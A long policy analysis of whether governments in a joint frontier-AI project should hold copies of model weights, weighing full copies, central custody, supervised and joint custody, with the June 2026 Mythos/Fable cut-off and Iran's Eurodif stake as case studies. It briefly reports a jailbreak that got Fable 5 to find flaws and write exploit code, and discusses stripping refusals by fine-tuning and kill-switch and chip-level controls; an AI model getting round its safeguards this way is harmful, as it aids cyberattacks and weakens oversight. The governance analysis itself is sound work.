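# Member-state claims to copies of jointly developed frontier model weights

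## What model weights are and what a member state could ask for

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that a computer sets while training it. Anyone who has the weights, the software and enough chips can run the model. Companies hold the weights of most leading systems today. If several governments set up a joint project, an organisation in which they fund, own and oversee the development of one model, they will have to agree on who may hold its weights. The question matters most for a frontier model, a general-purpose system at or near the highest capability reached so far.

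A government that takes part in such a project (a member) has reason to ask for the weights, because a partner that alone holds them can later raise the price, restrict use or cut off access. The other members have reason to hesitate, because each additional holder is another place the weights can leak from and another government that can alter the model as it likes.

### Training, weights and inference

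A language model is a very long arithmetic formula. Software cuts text into short fragments called tokens, turns each one into a list of numbers, and combines those numbers with the weights, layer after layer. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. Chatham House, the London policy institute, defines weights as the learned parameters that determine a model's behaviour. Engineers use "weights" and "parameters" almost interchangeably.

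At the start of training the weights are random, so the predictions are useless. The computer compares its prediction for a passage with the token that came next and works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where w is the weight, L is the error and η is a small step size. After trillions of tokens, the model continues text well. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and graded answers so that it follows instructions. Safety training is the part of this further training that makes the model refuse certain requests.

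Inference means running the finished model. The computer produces one token, adds it to the text and runs the formula again, while the weights stay fixed.

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour through further training, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A justice ministry might fine-tune a model on its own country's case law, but somebody else might use the same procedure to stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

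Most people use these models remotely. Their text goes to the operator's data centre and the answer comes back through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay in the data centre. The operator can log users' requests, refuse some of them, quickly replace the model or end the service.

### A small file and a large data centre

A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, or two terabytes if each is stored more precisely in two bytes. Either version fits on a portable drive, and the larger one can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. According to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, the physics laboratory CERN holds about one exabyte of experimental data, which is half a million times the size of the larger version.

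Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it. The weights have to fit in the chips' fast memory, and an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes. The two-byte version needs at least 25 of these chips and the one-byte version at least 13, not counting memory for the text being processed. A ministry or a military staff could operate that many chips.

Serving a whole country takes much more hardware, as a rough estimate shows. Each token requires about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹² for a model with a trillion weights. If a chip sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, around a third of the H100's peak at two-byte precision, it can handle 150 tokens a second. Fifty million people who each use 20,000 tokens a day, reading and writing combined, need about 11.6 million tokens a second, or about 77,000 chips. Many models activate only some of their weights for each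 token, and a model that activates a tenth would need about 7,700 chips. Daytime peaks would raise that number. All of these assumptions are debatable, but for comparison, Germany's Jupiter, one of Europe's largest public supercomputers, has about 24,000 such chips for all its users.

A government with a copy of the weights and little hardware could run the model for a few critical offices after a cut-off, but not for its hospitals, firms and schools.

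### Projects and proposals so far

As of early December 2026, no group of governments is running a project to build a frontier model, but seven European states have announced something close to one. The French presidency's communiqué *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), issued on 2 December, presents the European Future AI Initiative, a joint laboratory of Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland with the European Commission.

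Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. The founders put the first phase's resources at more than €1 billion. Private partners such as the chipmaker AMD are expected to provide €800 million of that over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven states are also considering contributing 100 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously.

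It is unclear whether the laboratory will build a frontier model. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the laboratory's purpose as work on "frontier AI models", while Libnanews lists models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science. The seven governments that announced the shared laboratory have not settled who may hold what it makes, and the founders have not set licence terms for its models or their parameters.

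Other ventures are less similar to a frontier model developed jointly by states. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation, but AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) describes a body for cooperation and governance and does not mention building a model. The plan in AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* aims for shared frontier models, but through a consortium of institutions and individuals without a treaty. CERN's model with the French company Mistral will cover only collider physics.

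Two written proposals deal directly with the custody of weights. The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes developing artificial general intelligence (AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people) through a US-led organisation modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted online in July 2025) outlines a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would train frontier models and share access to them. Both proposals are sketches, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes its own material as closer to work in progress than to the organisation's usual publications.

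### What a government could claim

"Access to the model" can mean at least seven things, and a government that wins one of them may still lack what it wanted.

Remote use is the least a member could expect. Forethought would sell cheap, restricted API access even to non-members, provided they stop training frontier models themselves. Belfield thinks central access lowers the risk of theft and misuse. The member gets the model's answers, but the operator can read its questions and decides how long the service lasts.

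A member with a guaranteed share of computing capacity doesn't have to queue with other users. Its health service can plan around a reserved number of chips, and in an emergency the members already know how much capacity each is entitled to. Some of that capacity might be in the member's own territory, as Forethought proposes placing half of the project's computing outside the United States. A host government could seize those machines in a dispute, but without usable weights it could only run other models on them.

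A licence lets a member state adapt the model, build it into products and offer it to others in its own country, which capacity alone does not. In Forethought's draft treaty, the project owns the models, and transferring the intellectual property to a company requires a two-thirds vote. Even a state with a generous licence could lose access if the project can revoke the licence and the model still runs on the project's machines.

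A member that holds the final weights no longer has that exposure. It can run the model in a building with no outside connection, ask it questions that no partner sees, fine-tune it without consent, and keep using it after leaving the project. Some of this may breach the treaty, but the project can no longer prevent it by cutting off access.

A government might go further and ask for the weights from before safety training, so that it could set the model's limits itself. A defence ministry may want help with cyber operations that the final model is trained to refuse, or a government may want refusals that match its own law. A member that already holds the final weights would gain less from the earlier ones, because it can remove many refusals by fine-tuning. The earlier weights would still save it that work and avoid the damage that careless fine-tuning can do to the model's other skills.

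The remaining members would still have cause to object. Forethought's draft calls for models that nobody can realistically make unsafe, and for an AI loyal to no single country or person. A government with the earlier weights could train the model to have whatever loyalty it liked. Handing over even the final weights would be hard to reconcile with the first requirement.

Belfield expected a joint project to decide on its next cluster and training run roughly every one to two years, so a government that received only one delivery of weights would soon have an outdated model. A right to later versions keeps the member current and restores some leverage to the project, which can withhold the next delivery from a member that has broken the rules.

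The largest claim covers the code and methods for training a successor: the training programs, the data, the records of failed experiments and the experience of the staff. A member with all of this could leave and continue alone, if it could pay. Belfield put a frontier training run at $10–100 million in 2024, with the computing cluster costing about ten times as much, and projected runs of $10–100 billion within a decade. The member might also need permission, because Forethought's draft requires members to get the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, about fifty times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

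A member state could have one of these claims met without the others. For example, an engineer on secondment can bring home much of the method without any of the weights, and a treaty could give a state the current weights but no right to next year's.

### How weights differ from a reactor or a laboratory

Earlier arrangements between governments for sharing expensive technology are tempting models. Belfield compares the delivery of weights with the shipment of low-enriched uranium from a central enrichment plant to power stations. Inspectors watch the stations for diverted material, and would similarly watch the holders of weights for copying and dangerous fine-tuning.

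Model weights would need inspection, as uranium does, but the same method would not work as well. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that arrived, subtract what the reactor used and check whether any is missing. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so this kind of check would not detect it. Inspectors would have to establish that nobody had copied the file off the machine, which is much harder than weighing fuel.

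Running a model does not use up its weights, which are the same numbers after a billion answers as after the first. A reactor burns its fuel, so a supplier can eventually shut it down by stopping deliveries, but weights never need to be resupplied. This also changes the argument over fairness. Time on a particle accelerator is scarce, and an hour given to one team is lost to another. A second copy of the weights takes nothing from whoever holds the first, and making it costs almost nothing compared with the training run. A project that refuses a member a copy therefore has to justify the refusal on grounds of security or control, not scarcity.

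The most consequential difference is that a project cannot be sure of recovering weights once it has shared them. A departing member can return a disk and certify that it has deleted everything else, but no inspection can prove that no other copy exists. Hardware that never reveals the weights in readable form would lower this risk without removing it. This favours waiting, because a project can deliver a copy later but cannot undo a delivery after a coup, a hostile election result or a leak. A member can answer that it wants the copy in case its partners turn against it, when a promise of later delivery would be worth very little.

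The chips are physical, scarce and countable. Forethought makes the right to buy frontier chips a benefit of membership, and Belfield treats access to them as a main incentive to join. An expelled member would keep its copy of the weights and its existing machines, but it might struggle to replace those machines or add more. This sanction would take years to work, which is too slow to stop misuse of a model the member is already running.

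### Four ways to settle the claim

The most generous arrangement gives every member a full copy of the weights, which it can run or alter without anyone's consent. Under central custody, only the project holds the weights, and members have guaranteed remote access to the model. A supervised copy is kept in the member's territory, subject to technical locks, licence terms and inspection. Belfield's licensed national bodies would work much like this. Under joint custody, as in Forethought's plan, the weights can be unlocked only when a threshold number of members agree, written k of n. With a threshold of 5 of 7, any five members can unlock the weights and any three can block them from being unlocked.

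None of the four arrangements determines who gets the training methods, later versions of the model, or the weights from before safety training. Negotiators would have to settle those separately, and a member content with remote use of the model might still insist on getting the training methods.

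## The case for giving every member a full copy

A government that holds a full copy of the weights can keep running the model whatever its partners decide. Supporters of this arrangement can point to June 2026, when a US government order led the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide, and allied governments could do little but ask for an exemption.

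### The cut-off of June 2026

In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. The organisations used it to search their own code under a programme called Project Glasswing and, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company said it would admit about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, once each had met its security requirements. By then it had also offered access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. A spokesperson told Dubois and Murgia (2026), in *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, that the two sides were still working out the conditions. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, name NATO as another recipient, but they mistake the model on offer for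 Mythos 5, which came out a week later.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the company received a directive, effective immediately, that barred all foreign nationals from both models wherever they lived, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

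Anthropic and the US government gave different accounts of the reason for the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. The Reuters reporters Freifeld and Shepardson saw the letter. Their article, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models.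 He relied on a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 export-control law. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the power before.

When the G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, they discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the American models despite the ban, three diplomatic sources told Rose, Rinke and Payne of Reuters. One source said delegates had raised the idea with US officials, mainly Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The partners could be countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The leaders were still discussing the scheme on the last day, when President Macron told reporters that he expected progress on access in the coming weeks.

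American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply the model to "certain trusted partners", which meant a list of named entities and their foreign employees, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) describes them as more than 100 US organisations. On the same day OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, so a customer hoping to switch to another American supplier would have faced restrictions there too.

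The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, while Anthropic was still working with officials on the return of its foreign Glasswing partners. The company announced the next day that both models were back. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

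### What the published proposals would give a member

Seven months before the cut-off, 29 researchers and policy specialists warned of something like it in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The memo discusses "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and hardware but too little to stay at the frontier alone. By its figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, so a bridge power that acts alone must choose between dependency and weakness.

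If a state depends on American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government could copy sensitive data, hold back the best models, demand worse terms of trade or cut off the service, and the supplier's values would shape every application built on the model. A state that limits its use of these systems to avoid those risks becomes weaker as the frontier states pull ahead in productivity, science and military power. The memo compares four ways out: buying access to closed models, using openly published ones, backing a national company, and forming a multinational partnership. It rates only the partnership well on competitiveness, sovereignty and cost together, although these ratings are judgements, not measurements.

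One sentence in the memo comes close to demanding national copies: defence planning and critical infrastructure "should not rely on systems where legal access may be revoked". Taken literally, this would rule out a model that partners hold and can switch off, as well as one that a foreign company holds. The memo's proposal does not go that far. Its partnership protects members through collective governance and guaranteed access, and an endnote lets the founders choose whether to license the models, run them centrally, publish them or combine these options. The memo assumes licensing, but only for illustration.

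Hatz, who co-wrote the memo, and Andersson Lipcsey returned to the argument after the June episode. They write that Europe's strongest cyber capability was "revocable at that government's discretion", meaning the US government's. Their remedy is again a partnership that guarantees its members access to its models.

Under Project Tapestry, a plan that the AI Alliance discussed at a workshop in Paris in May 2026, a consortium would train a base model and send it to every participant. Each would continue the training on its own data and run the result on its own terms. Participants could send back their changes to the weights without sharing the data, and reviewers would decide which changes to merge into the next base model. Christopher Nguyễn of the company Aitomatic, a co-organiser, called the principle "anti-capture", meaning that nobody should join and then "have things yanked from you"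 because somebody else changed strategy. He wanted the technical design to guarantee this, since policies can change. A participant whose contributions the reviewers reject would still have its own working version, much as a programmer can leave an open-source project and take the code along.

This proposal comes closest to giving every member a copy, but it would be a poor template for a treaty because countries would be only some of its participants. At the time of the workshop, the organisers had not yet chosen a starting model or built the governance and legal structure. They also describe the project as open, so it offers little guidance on a model that governments consider too dangerous to publish.

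The strongest language about ownership comes from Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, an essay he wrote within days of the order. He thinks Washington had domestic cybersecurity in mind and that cutting off its allies was "mere collateral damage". He argues that if frontier AI gives a decisive economic and military advantage, a country either owns such a system or is at the mercy of those who do. He proposes that a coalition, starting with the EU, Canada and Australia, spend about $500 billion over four years, more than half of it on some three million chips and the data centres to house them.

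In Leicht's plan, member states would own a frontier system by holding shares in the company that builds it, as with the European aircraft maker Airbus. No member would get its own copy of the weights, and states that pay in without joining the core group would get guaranteed access but not a full vote. Leicht doubts that any of this will happen. He says readers can take the essay either as a plan or as proof that the plan is hopeless, and he still considers access deals with the United States the best realistic option.

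None of these authors proposes giving every government an unrestricted copy, and neither do Forethought or Belfield. The case for doing so has to be reconstructed from their arguments for other arrangements.

### What a copy would secure

The first argument for full copies is insurance against losing access. A supporter would want each member to hold its copy in advance, because in the June episode Anthropic had no notice period in which to hand anything over. Even a small risk of such an order adds up over the life of a project. If the chance of losing access is 2% a year, it is 18% over ten years, and by then tax offices, hospitals and armed forces may all run on the model. A copy would age, but an older model is still better than none if these services have to continue. A copy would be useful even if no cut-off ever happened, because a partner gains little by threatening a member that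 can carry on alone.

A second reason for a member to want its own machines and weights is to protect state data. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a company can change its AI supplier, whereas citizens cannot opt out of the tax authority or the public health service. If those bodies send their questions to a foreign operator, they expose the data of people who never agreed to it. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could detect and study jailbreaks. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but many intelligence services would find it unacceptable. A government could avoid the problem by running its own copy.

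The same model's return on 1 July illustrates the argument about freedom to adapt. Anthropic had trained a new filter, working closely with the US government. The filter blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Customers abroad got the stricter filter without having a say. A member with the weights could choose its own balance between blocking misuse and allowing harmless requests, and could train the model on its own laws and languages, as Tapestry's organisers want. Much of that training could also be done on the project's machines, but only a full copy would let a member make the changes that worry the other members and that they would refuse.

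Supporters can also argue that governments will pay more if they get a copy to keep. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, or about $2.1 billion each for ten equal partners. A parliament voting on such a sum will ask what the country would have left if the partnership broke up. Once a member has paid for data centres in another country, it loses most of its bargaining power, and the host can change the terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A member that expects it to happen will pay less or stay out.

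A copy solves the problem for the contributor, but a member that already has the weights can stop contributing. Leicht expects the United States to offer individual members investment and export exemptions to lure them away. He would therefore make contributions hard to withdraw, so that a government that leaves loses what it put in. Full copies would remove much of that deterrent, because a departing member could keep the project's most valuable product.

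Fairness is a stronger argument for giving a copy to a large contributor than for giving one to every member. Abecassis and colleagues suggest following CERN's model of proportional contributions and scaling each country's licensing rights and access to what it contributes. Computing time can be divided this way, but a country that paid 2% of the bill would get the same weights as one that paid 40%. The small contributor can answer that its copy leaves the large contributor's copy intact, but the large contributor would still lose the advantage of having a model that others lack, which may be part of what it paid for.

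### Copies as a check on one member seizing control

The argument with the highest stakes is that full copies make it harder for one member to monopolize power. Leicht imagines frontier systems that make their owners as powerful as any nation. In a joint project with one set of weights, a host government that seized the site could gain that power in a day. Abecassis and colleagues argue more mildly that a single state faces few internal limits on withholding its technology, while partners with different interests make blanket withholding harder to sustain. Supporters of full copies would add that partners can resist better if they already hold the model. With copies in seven capitals, a member that wanted a monopoly would have to disable the other six copies.

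Giving every member a copy makes it less likely that only abusive governments hold the model, but more likely that at least one abusive government holds it. Suppose that each of seven governments has an independent 5% chance, during the life of the project, of coming under leaders who would abuse the model. If one government hosts the only weights, there is a 5% chance that such leaders control them alone. If all seven hold copies, the chance that all seven have such leaders is less than one in a billion, but the chance that at least one does rises to 30%. The 5% is invented, but both effects hold for any such figure.

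Giving every member a full copy would help protect member states from one another, but it would do little about other abuses. If a government used the model to dominate its neighbours, the neighbours' own copies would help them defend themselves. Those copies would do nothing for citizens whose own leaders used the model for surveillance, and little against a regime that wanted help with a biological weapon.

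Full copies also balance power only among states with comparable hardware. According to the Oxford memo's count for October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 combined. If all seven were members and held identical weights, the United States could still run its copy on nearly 14 times as many chips as the other six combined. To balance power, members would have to spread the chips as well as the weights.

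### Customers of a company and owners of a project

Anthropic's foreign users in June were customers of a private company under American law, with no vote and no treaty. Members of a joint project would be its owners, and a host that deliberately shut them out would be breaking a promise to governments that had paid for the model. If Leicht is right that Washington barely thought about its allies, seats on a project's board would have made that oversight much less likely. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a joint project's host would cut off its partners.

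The comparison with a joint project is stronger on the operator's vulnerability to government orders. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day because Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. A joint project's staff and machines would also be in some country, and that country's government could give them a similar order unless the treaty exempted them from its authority. An order based on nationality would do even more damage to a joint project, because a laboratory staffed by seven countries might lose most of its researchers, whereas Anthropic had to exclude some of its employees.

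It is less clear that a copy would have helped in June 2026. The order covered two models that had been on the market for three days. Anthropic said that all its other models were unaffected, which should include Mythos Preview, the version it had offered to European bodies. If a joint project had last delivered weights a few months earlier, its members would have been in much the same position, able to run the previous model but not the newest one. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities, so even a short interruption did harm. A copy would have prevented that harm only if the project had delivered the weights on the day of release. Copies would be more useful in a cut-off that lasted longer or covered more models.

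American law complicates the delivery of copies by any project based in the United States. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it is doubtful that a company exports anything when it answers a question from abroad, because the user never sees the weights. Handing over the weights, however, probably counts as a release of technology. The government would therefore have a stronger legal basis for blocking delivery of a copy than for blocking a remote service.

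Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the US licence requirement of 12 June covered re-export and transfers within a country as well as export. A member that already held the weights could therefore face American legal claims over what it did with them next, though the United States could not switch off that member's machines. Supporters of full copies would conclude that each new version should leave the host country as soon as it is finished, before any dispute begins.

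Opponents can cite the same episode. The dispute began with a gap in a model's safeguards, and Anthropic closed most of it within three weeks by changing a filter on its own service. If seven governments had run their own copies, the new filter would have protected none of them until each chose to install it, and a government that preferred the model without the filter could have left it out.

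## The case for keeping the weights with the project and guaranteeing access

If only the joint project holds the weights, it can change a safeguard for every member at once. Under this arrangement, called central custody, members use the model remotely and receive guarantees of service instead of copies. Two published designs develop parts of this arrangement. In the first of Belfield's two options, users in every member country reach the model through the project's own API. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would keep the project's most dangerous models on machines that the project runs itself.

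### What a single operator can do

Belfield would build the clusters in the United States and have American security agencies protect the buildings, networks and staff. He considered spreading the machines over several countries but expected this to raise costs, weaken security and make inspections harder. In one experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when separate sites shared the work. Strict security is also hard on staff, who may have to disclose their finances, ask permission before travelling to a conference and work in windowless rooms without their phones. Under central custody, only one organisation has to enforce these rules, whereas if every member held a copy, each would have to enforce them on its own staff, and a thief would target the member with the weakest enforcement.

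An operator that handles all the requests can also notice misuse that no single member would see. Someone planning a cyberattack might divide the work among accounts in three countries so that each request looks harmless. Three national operators would each see only a third of the plan, and they might not share what they saw with each other.

Some dangers are discovered only after a model is in use, and the operator then has to withdraw it quickly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that both the technical staff and the leadership of a US government project be able to trigger an emergency pause. If the project runs the only copy, a pause reaches every user within minutes.

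Central custody would also make it harder for a member to develop the model further on its own. Without the weights, a government cannot secretly continue training the model or train away its refusals. It could train a smaller model on the answers it receives, but that takes a very large number of requests, which the operator would probably notice.

The drawback is that a project able to withdraw a dangerous model can also cut off a member. Belfield mentions a smaller drawback, since running the model in several countries would be more efficient and give faster replies. For most office work, slower replies would hardly matter.

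### Keeping back only the most dangerous models

*Building CERN for AI*, a think-tank blueprint by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), proposes a European institution costing €30–35 billion in its first three years. Its first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The institution would publish its early models openly. Once models became too dangerous to publish, qualified firms could obtain the weights under a secure licence in return for funding the research. Only models that posed extreme security risks would stay inside the institution, where a product team would run them for customers.

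Withholding only dangerous models answers a common complaint about central custody, that it withholds harmless ones too. Members would depend on the institution only where the danger justified it. However, the withheld models would also be the most capable, so members would depend more on the institution as the models became more valuable.

The blueprint is less helpful on what a government could demand. Its licences go to firms, and at the last stage it offers member countries a possible share of the revenue. Member states would keep ultimate control through a board of their representatives, which would set strategy and largely stay out of daily operations. The founders would still have to decide whether suspending a member's service counts as strategy or daily operations, because if it counts as daily operations, managers could cut off a member's access to the model without a board vote.

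### What could back a promise of access

Belfield's design gives members few ways to make the host keep its promises. He expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting the other participants, who could object or leave, but a member that left would not get a copy of the model. A treaty would need to give members stronger ways to enforce the host's promises.

The treaty could reserve a fixed share of the chips for each member. A member can measure how many tokens a second it receives, so it would notice if the operator quietly slowed its service. The treaty could also make suspension difficult to approve. In Forethought's draft, the United States has 52% of the votes and can decide most questions alone, but major decisions, including those on deployment, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine). If suspending a member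 counted as a major decision, the United States could not do it alone without openly breaking the treaty. Both provisions would discourage petty or hasty interference with a member's access, but neither would stop a host government that was prepared to break the treaty and order the operator to cut off that access.

A government may worry about who reads its questions even when the service is reliable, so state data needs separate protection. Confidential computing runs software inside protected hardware that hides the data from the machine's owner. The hardware first sends the member a signed measurement of the software it is running. The member compares this with the measurement of a version its own experts have inspected. If the two match, the member encrypts its question with a key that only the protected hardware can use. The answer comes back encrypted in the same way.

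If this works, the operator can no longer read the requests, so it also loses the ability to detect misuse that made central custody attractive. A compromise would be to run the misuse filter inside the protected hardware and let it report only which rule a request had broken. The members would have to agree on the rules beforehand, and an intelligence service might reject even this limited reporting. Private processing also protects only the members' secrets and does not ensure that the model stays available to them.

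Data centres in several countries could maintain access if the host government ordered a cut-off. Forethought's plan would put half of the computing outside the United States, so an American order would not necessarily stop it. But those sites would help only if they held usable weights, could run without instructions from headquarters, and had staff willing to defy the host. Forethought would contract the development to companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and American companies obey American orders, as the June 2026 cut-off showed. The project would therefore do better to employ the operators abroad itself. Even then, a government could seize the site on its own soil and obtain something close to a full copy.

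A treaty could also fine a host that interrupts the service, but the fine deters only to the extent that the members can collect it. If the fine is $10 billion and the host thinks the members have a one-in-five chance of collecting it, the expected cost is $2 billion. A government that believes the model will decide a war or a generation of economic growth would pay even the full $10 billion without much hesitation.

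Forethought's draft goes further and gives the leaders of all the founding members kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States seizes the machines after they have produced AGI. A switch that only cut the power would be useless once the host's soldiers controlled the building. Belfield describes chip features that would be harder to get round. In one, a small processor on the chip regularly requires a new signed certificate, and the chip slows down or stops if none arrives. In another, the chips begin a large training run only after every party has approved it. He suggested both as ways to discourage chip smuggling, and their development had only begun when he wrote in 2024.

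Such features would let the other members deny a host the use of the project's machines. This would not restore their own service, because a shutdown ends it for everyone. A shutdown would also come too late if the host had already copied the weights to other chips, which the United States has in large supply. If any one of nine leaders can stop the service, a reckless leader can stop it for the other eight, so the treaty might require two or three to act together.

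Most of these guarantees can only penalize a host that has decided to break its word. The exceptions are foreign sites with usable weights, which can keep the service going, and shut-down powers, which can deprive the host of the project's machines. Both depend on preparations made before the dispute.

### Iran's share of Eurodif

Critics of guaranteed access can point to Eurodif, a company that France and several partners founded in 1973 to enrich uranium for power stations. The partners put in money and bought the fuel, but the plant was in France and only France had access to the technology. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, French law alone governed the company, whereas its competitor Urenco was based on an agreement among three governments.

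Iran took over a 10% share of Eurodif when Sweden left in 1974 (Nephew and Clawson 2025, *An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*). It held the share through its atomic energy organisation, which owned 40% of Sofidif, a joint company that owned 25% of Eurodif. The stake entitled Iran to 10% of the enriched uranium. Under agreements signed in February 1975, Iran also lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, and the French state guaranteed repayment. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment.

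Iran was the first to break the arrangement. The facts appear in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation. In June 1979, after the revolution, the new government gave notice that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would take no more enriched uranium. It had stopped placing orders and paying its bills months earlier. The plant only began operating that year, and Iran received no uranium at first because it had cancelled.

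France still owed Iran the loan, and Eurodif and Sofidif asked a Paris court to freeze the repayment as security for their own claims. The court provisionally set the amount at nine billion francs. An appeal court lifted the freeze in 1982, another restored it in 1986, and the Court of Cassation rejected Iran's final appeal in March 1989. Iran had financed the plant, but the host country's law let its opponents withhold its money. An AI treaty could put the host's money at risk instead, by requiring the host to deposit a large sum with a bank in a third country. The bank would pay the members if their service stopped.

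Iran got the money back slowly and amid violence. Pro-Iranian kidnappers in Lebanon demanded the repayment as a condition for freeing French hostages, though both governments denied any connection. Nephew and Clawson note that terrorists murdered Georges Besse, who had long run Eurodif, in November 1986, a week before France agreed to repay. The murder cannot have prompted the agreement, because the Los Angeles Times (1986) had reported an accord in October, based on a tentative deal from July. Iran's state news agency, quoted in the Los Angeles Times's *The World* (1986), said the first $330 million arrived in November.

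The final settlement, at the end of 1991, brought the total to $1.6 billion, including interest. US consumer prices were by then about two and a half times their 1975 level, so Iran recovered roughly two-thirds of its loan's original value. French firms received compensation for the cancelled contracts, partly from an export insurer.

By then Iran had changed its mind and wanted the uranium. In July 1991 its foreign minister was in Paris to conclude the settlement when, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*, he made a last-minute request for enriched uranium. France refused, saying that the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was also under Western sanctions. Iran then accepted terms that confirmed the refusal. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) described the 1991 agreements as giving Iran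 neither access to the technology nor any right to take enriched uranium. Iran kept its shares, but in 2007 France blocked the dividend, citing a UN resolution that froze the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

Iran gave its own version in a note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated in 2010 as *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent*. In it, Iran protests that it never received any enrichment services despite being a 10% owner and billion-dollar lender, but does not mention the 1979 cancellation or the 1991 terms. Its other complaints are stronger, if accurate. Iran accuses the US government of blocking finished reactor fuel in 1980 and not letting the manufacturer refund the more than $2 million Iran had paid. It also says that France kept 50 tonnes of Iran's unenriched uranium despite a court decision in Lausanne.

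Iranian officials cite Eurodif to justify enriching uranium at home, but the order of events weakens that claim. Iran told the IAEA that it had decided in the mid-1980s to buy enrichment technology on the black market, according to a 2007 agency report reproduced by the Acronym Institute. That was years before France refused delivery, although other suppliers' refusals may have played a part. Nephew and Clawson also think that Iran wants to keep the option of a nuclear weapon, which no fuel guarantee could satisfy.

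Eurodif kept supplying its European partners and sold fuel to reactors around the world, so it is weak evidence that a host will cut off a loyal, paying member. It is better evidence of what happens to a guarantee after a political break, because Iran waited twelve years for its money and never got the product. The other partners might call that a success, since if the shah had received the nuclear equivalent of a full copy of the weights, Iran's revolutionary government would have inherited it instead of a lawsuit.

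Losing an AI service would be harder to cope with than losing a fuel contract. A power company can draw on stored fuel while it looks for another supplier, but answers to future questions cannot be stored. The closest equivalent to a fuel reserve would be an older, less dangerous model that the project could license to every member. The blueprint's middle stage already allows for licensed weights, so it could include this. In a cut-off, members would lose the best model but keep a usable one, provided they had the chips to run it.

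### Whether mutual dependence would hold the host

Supporters of central custody can reply that Iran had nothing France needed once the plant was built. Some members of an AI project would have more leverage. The most advanced chips depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, on suppliers in Japan and South Korea, and on the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print the circuits. If Washington cut off its partners' access to the model, they could withhold chips or the machines to make them.

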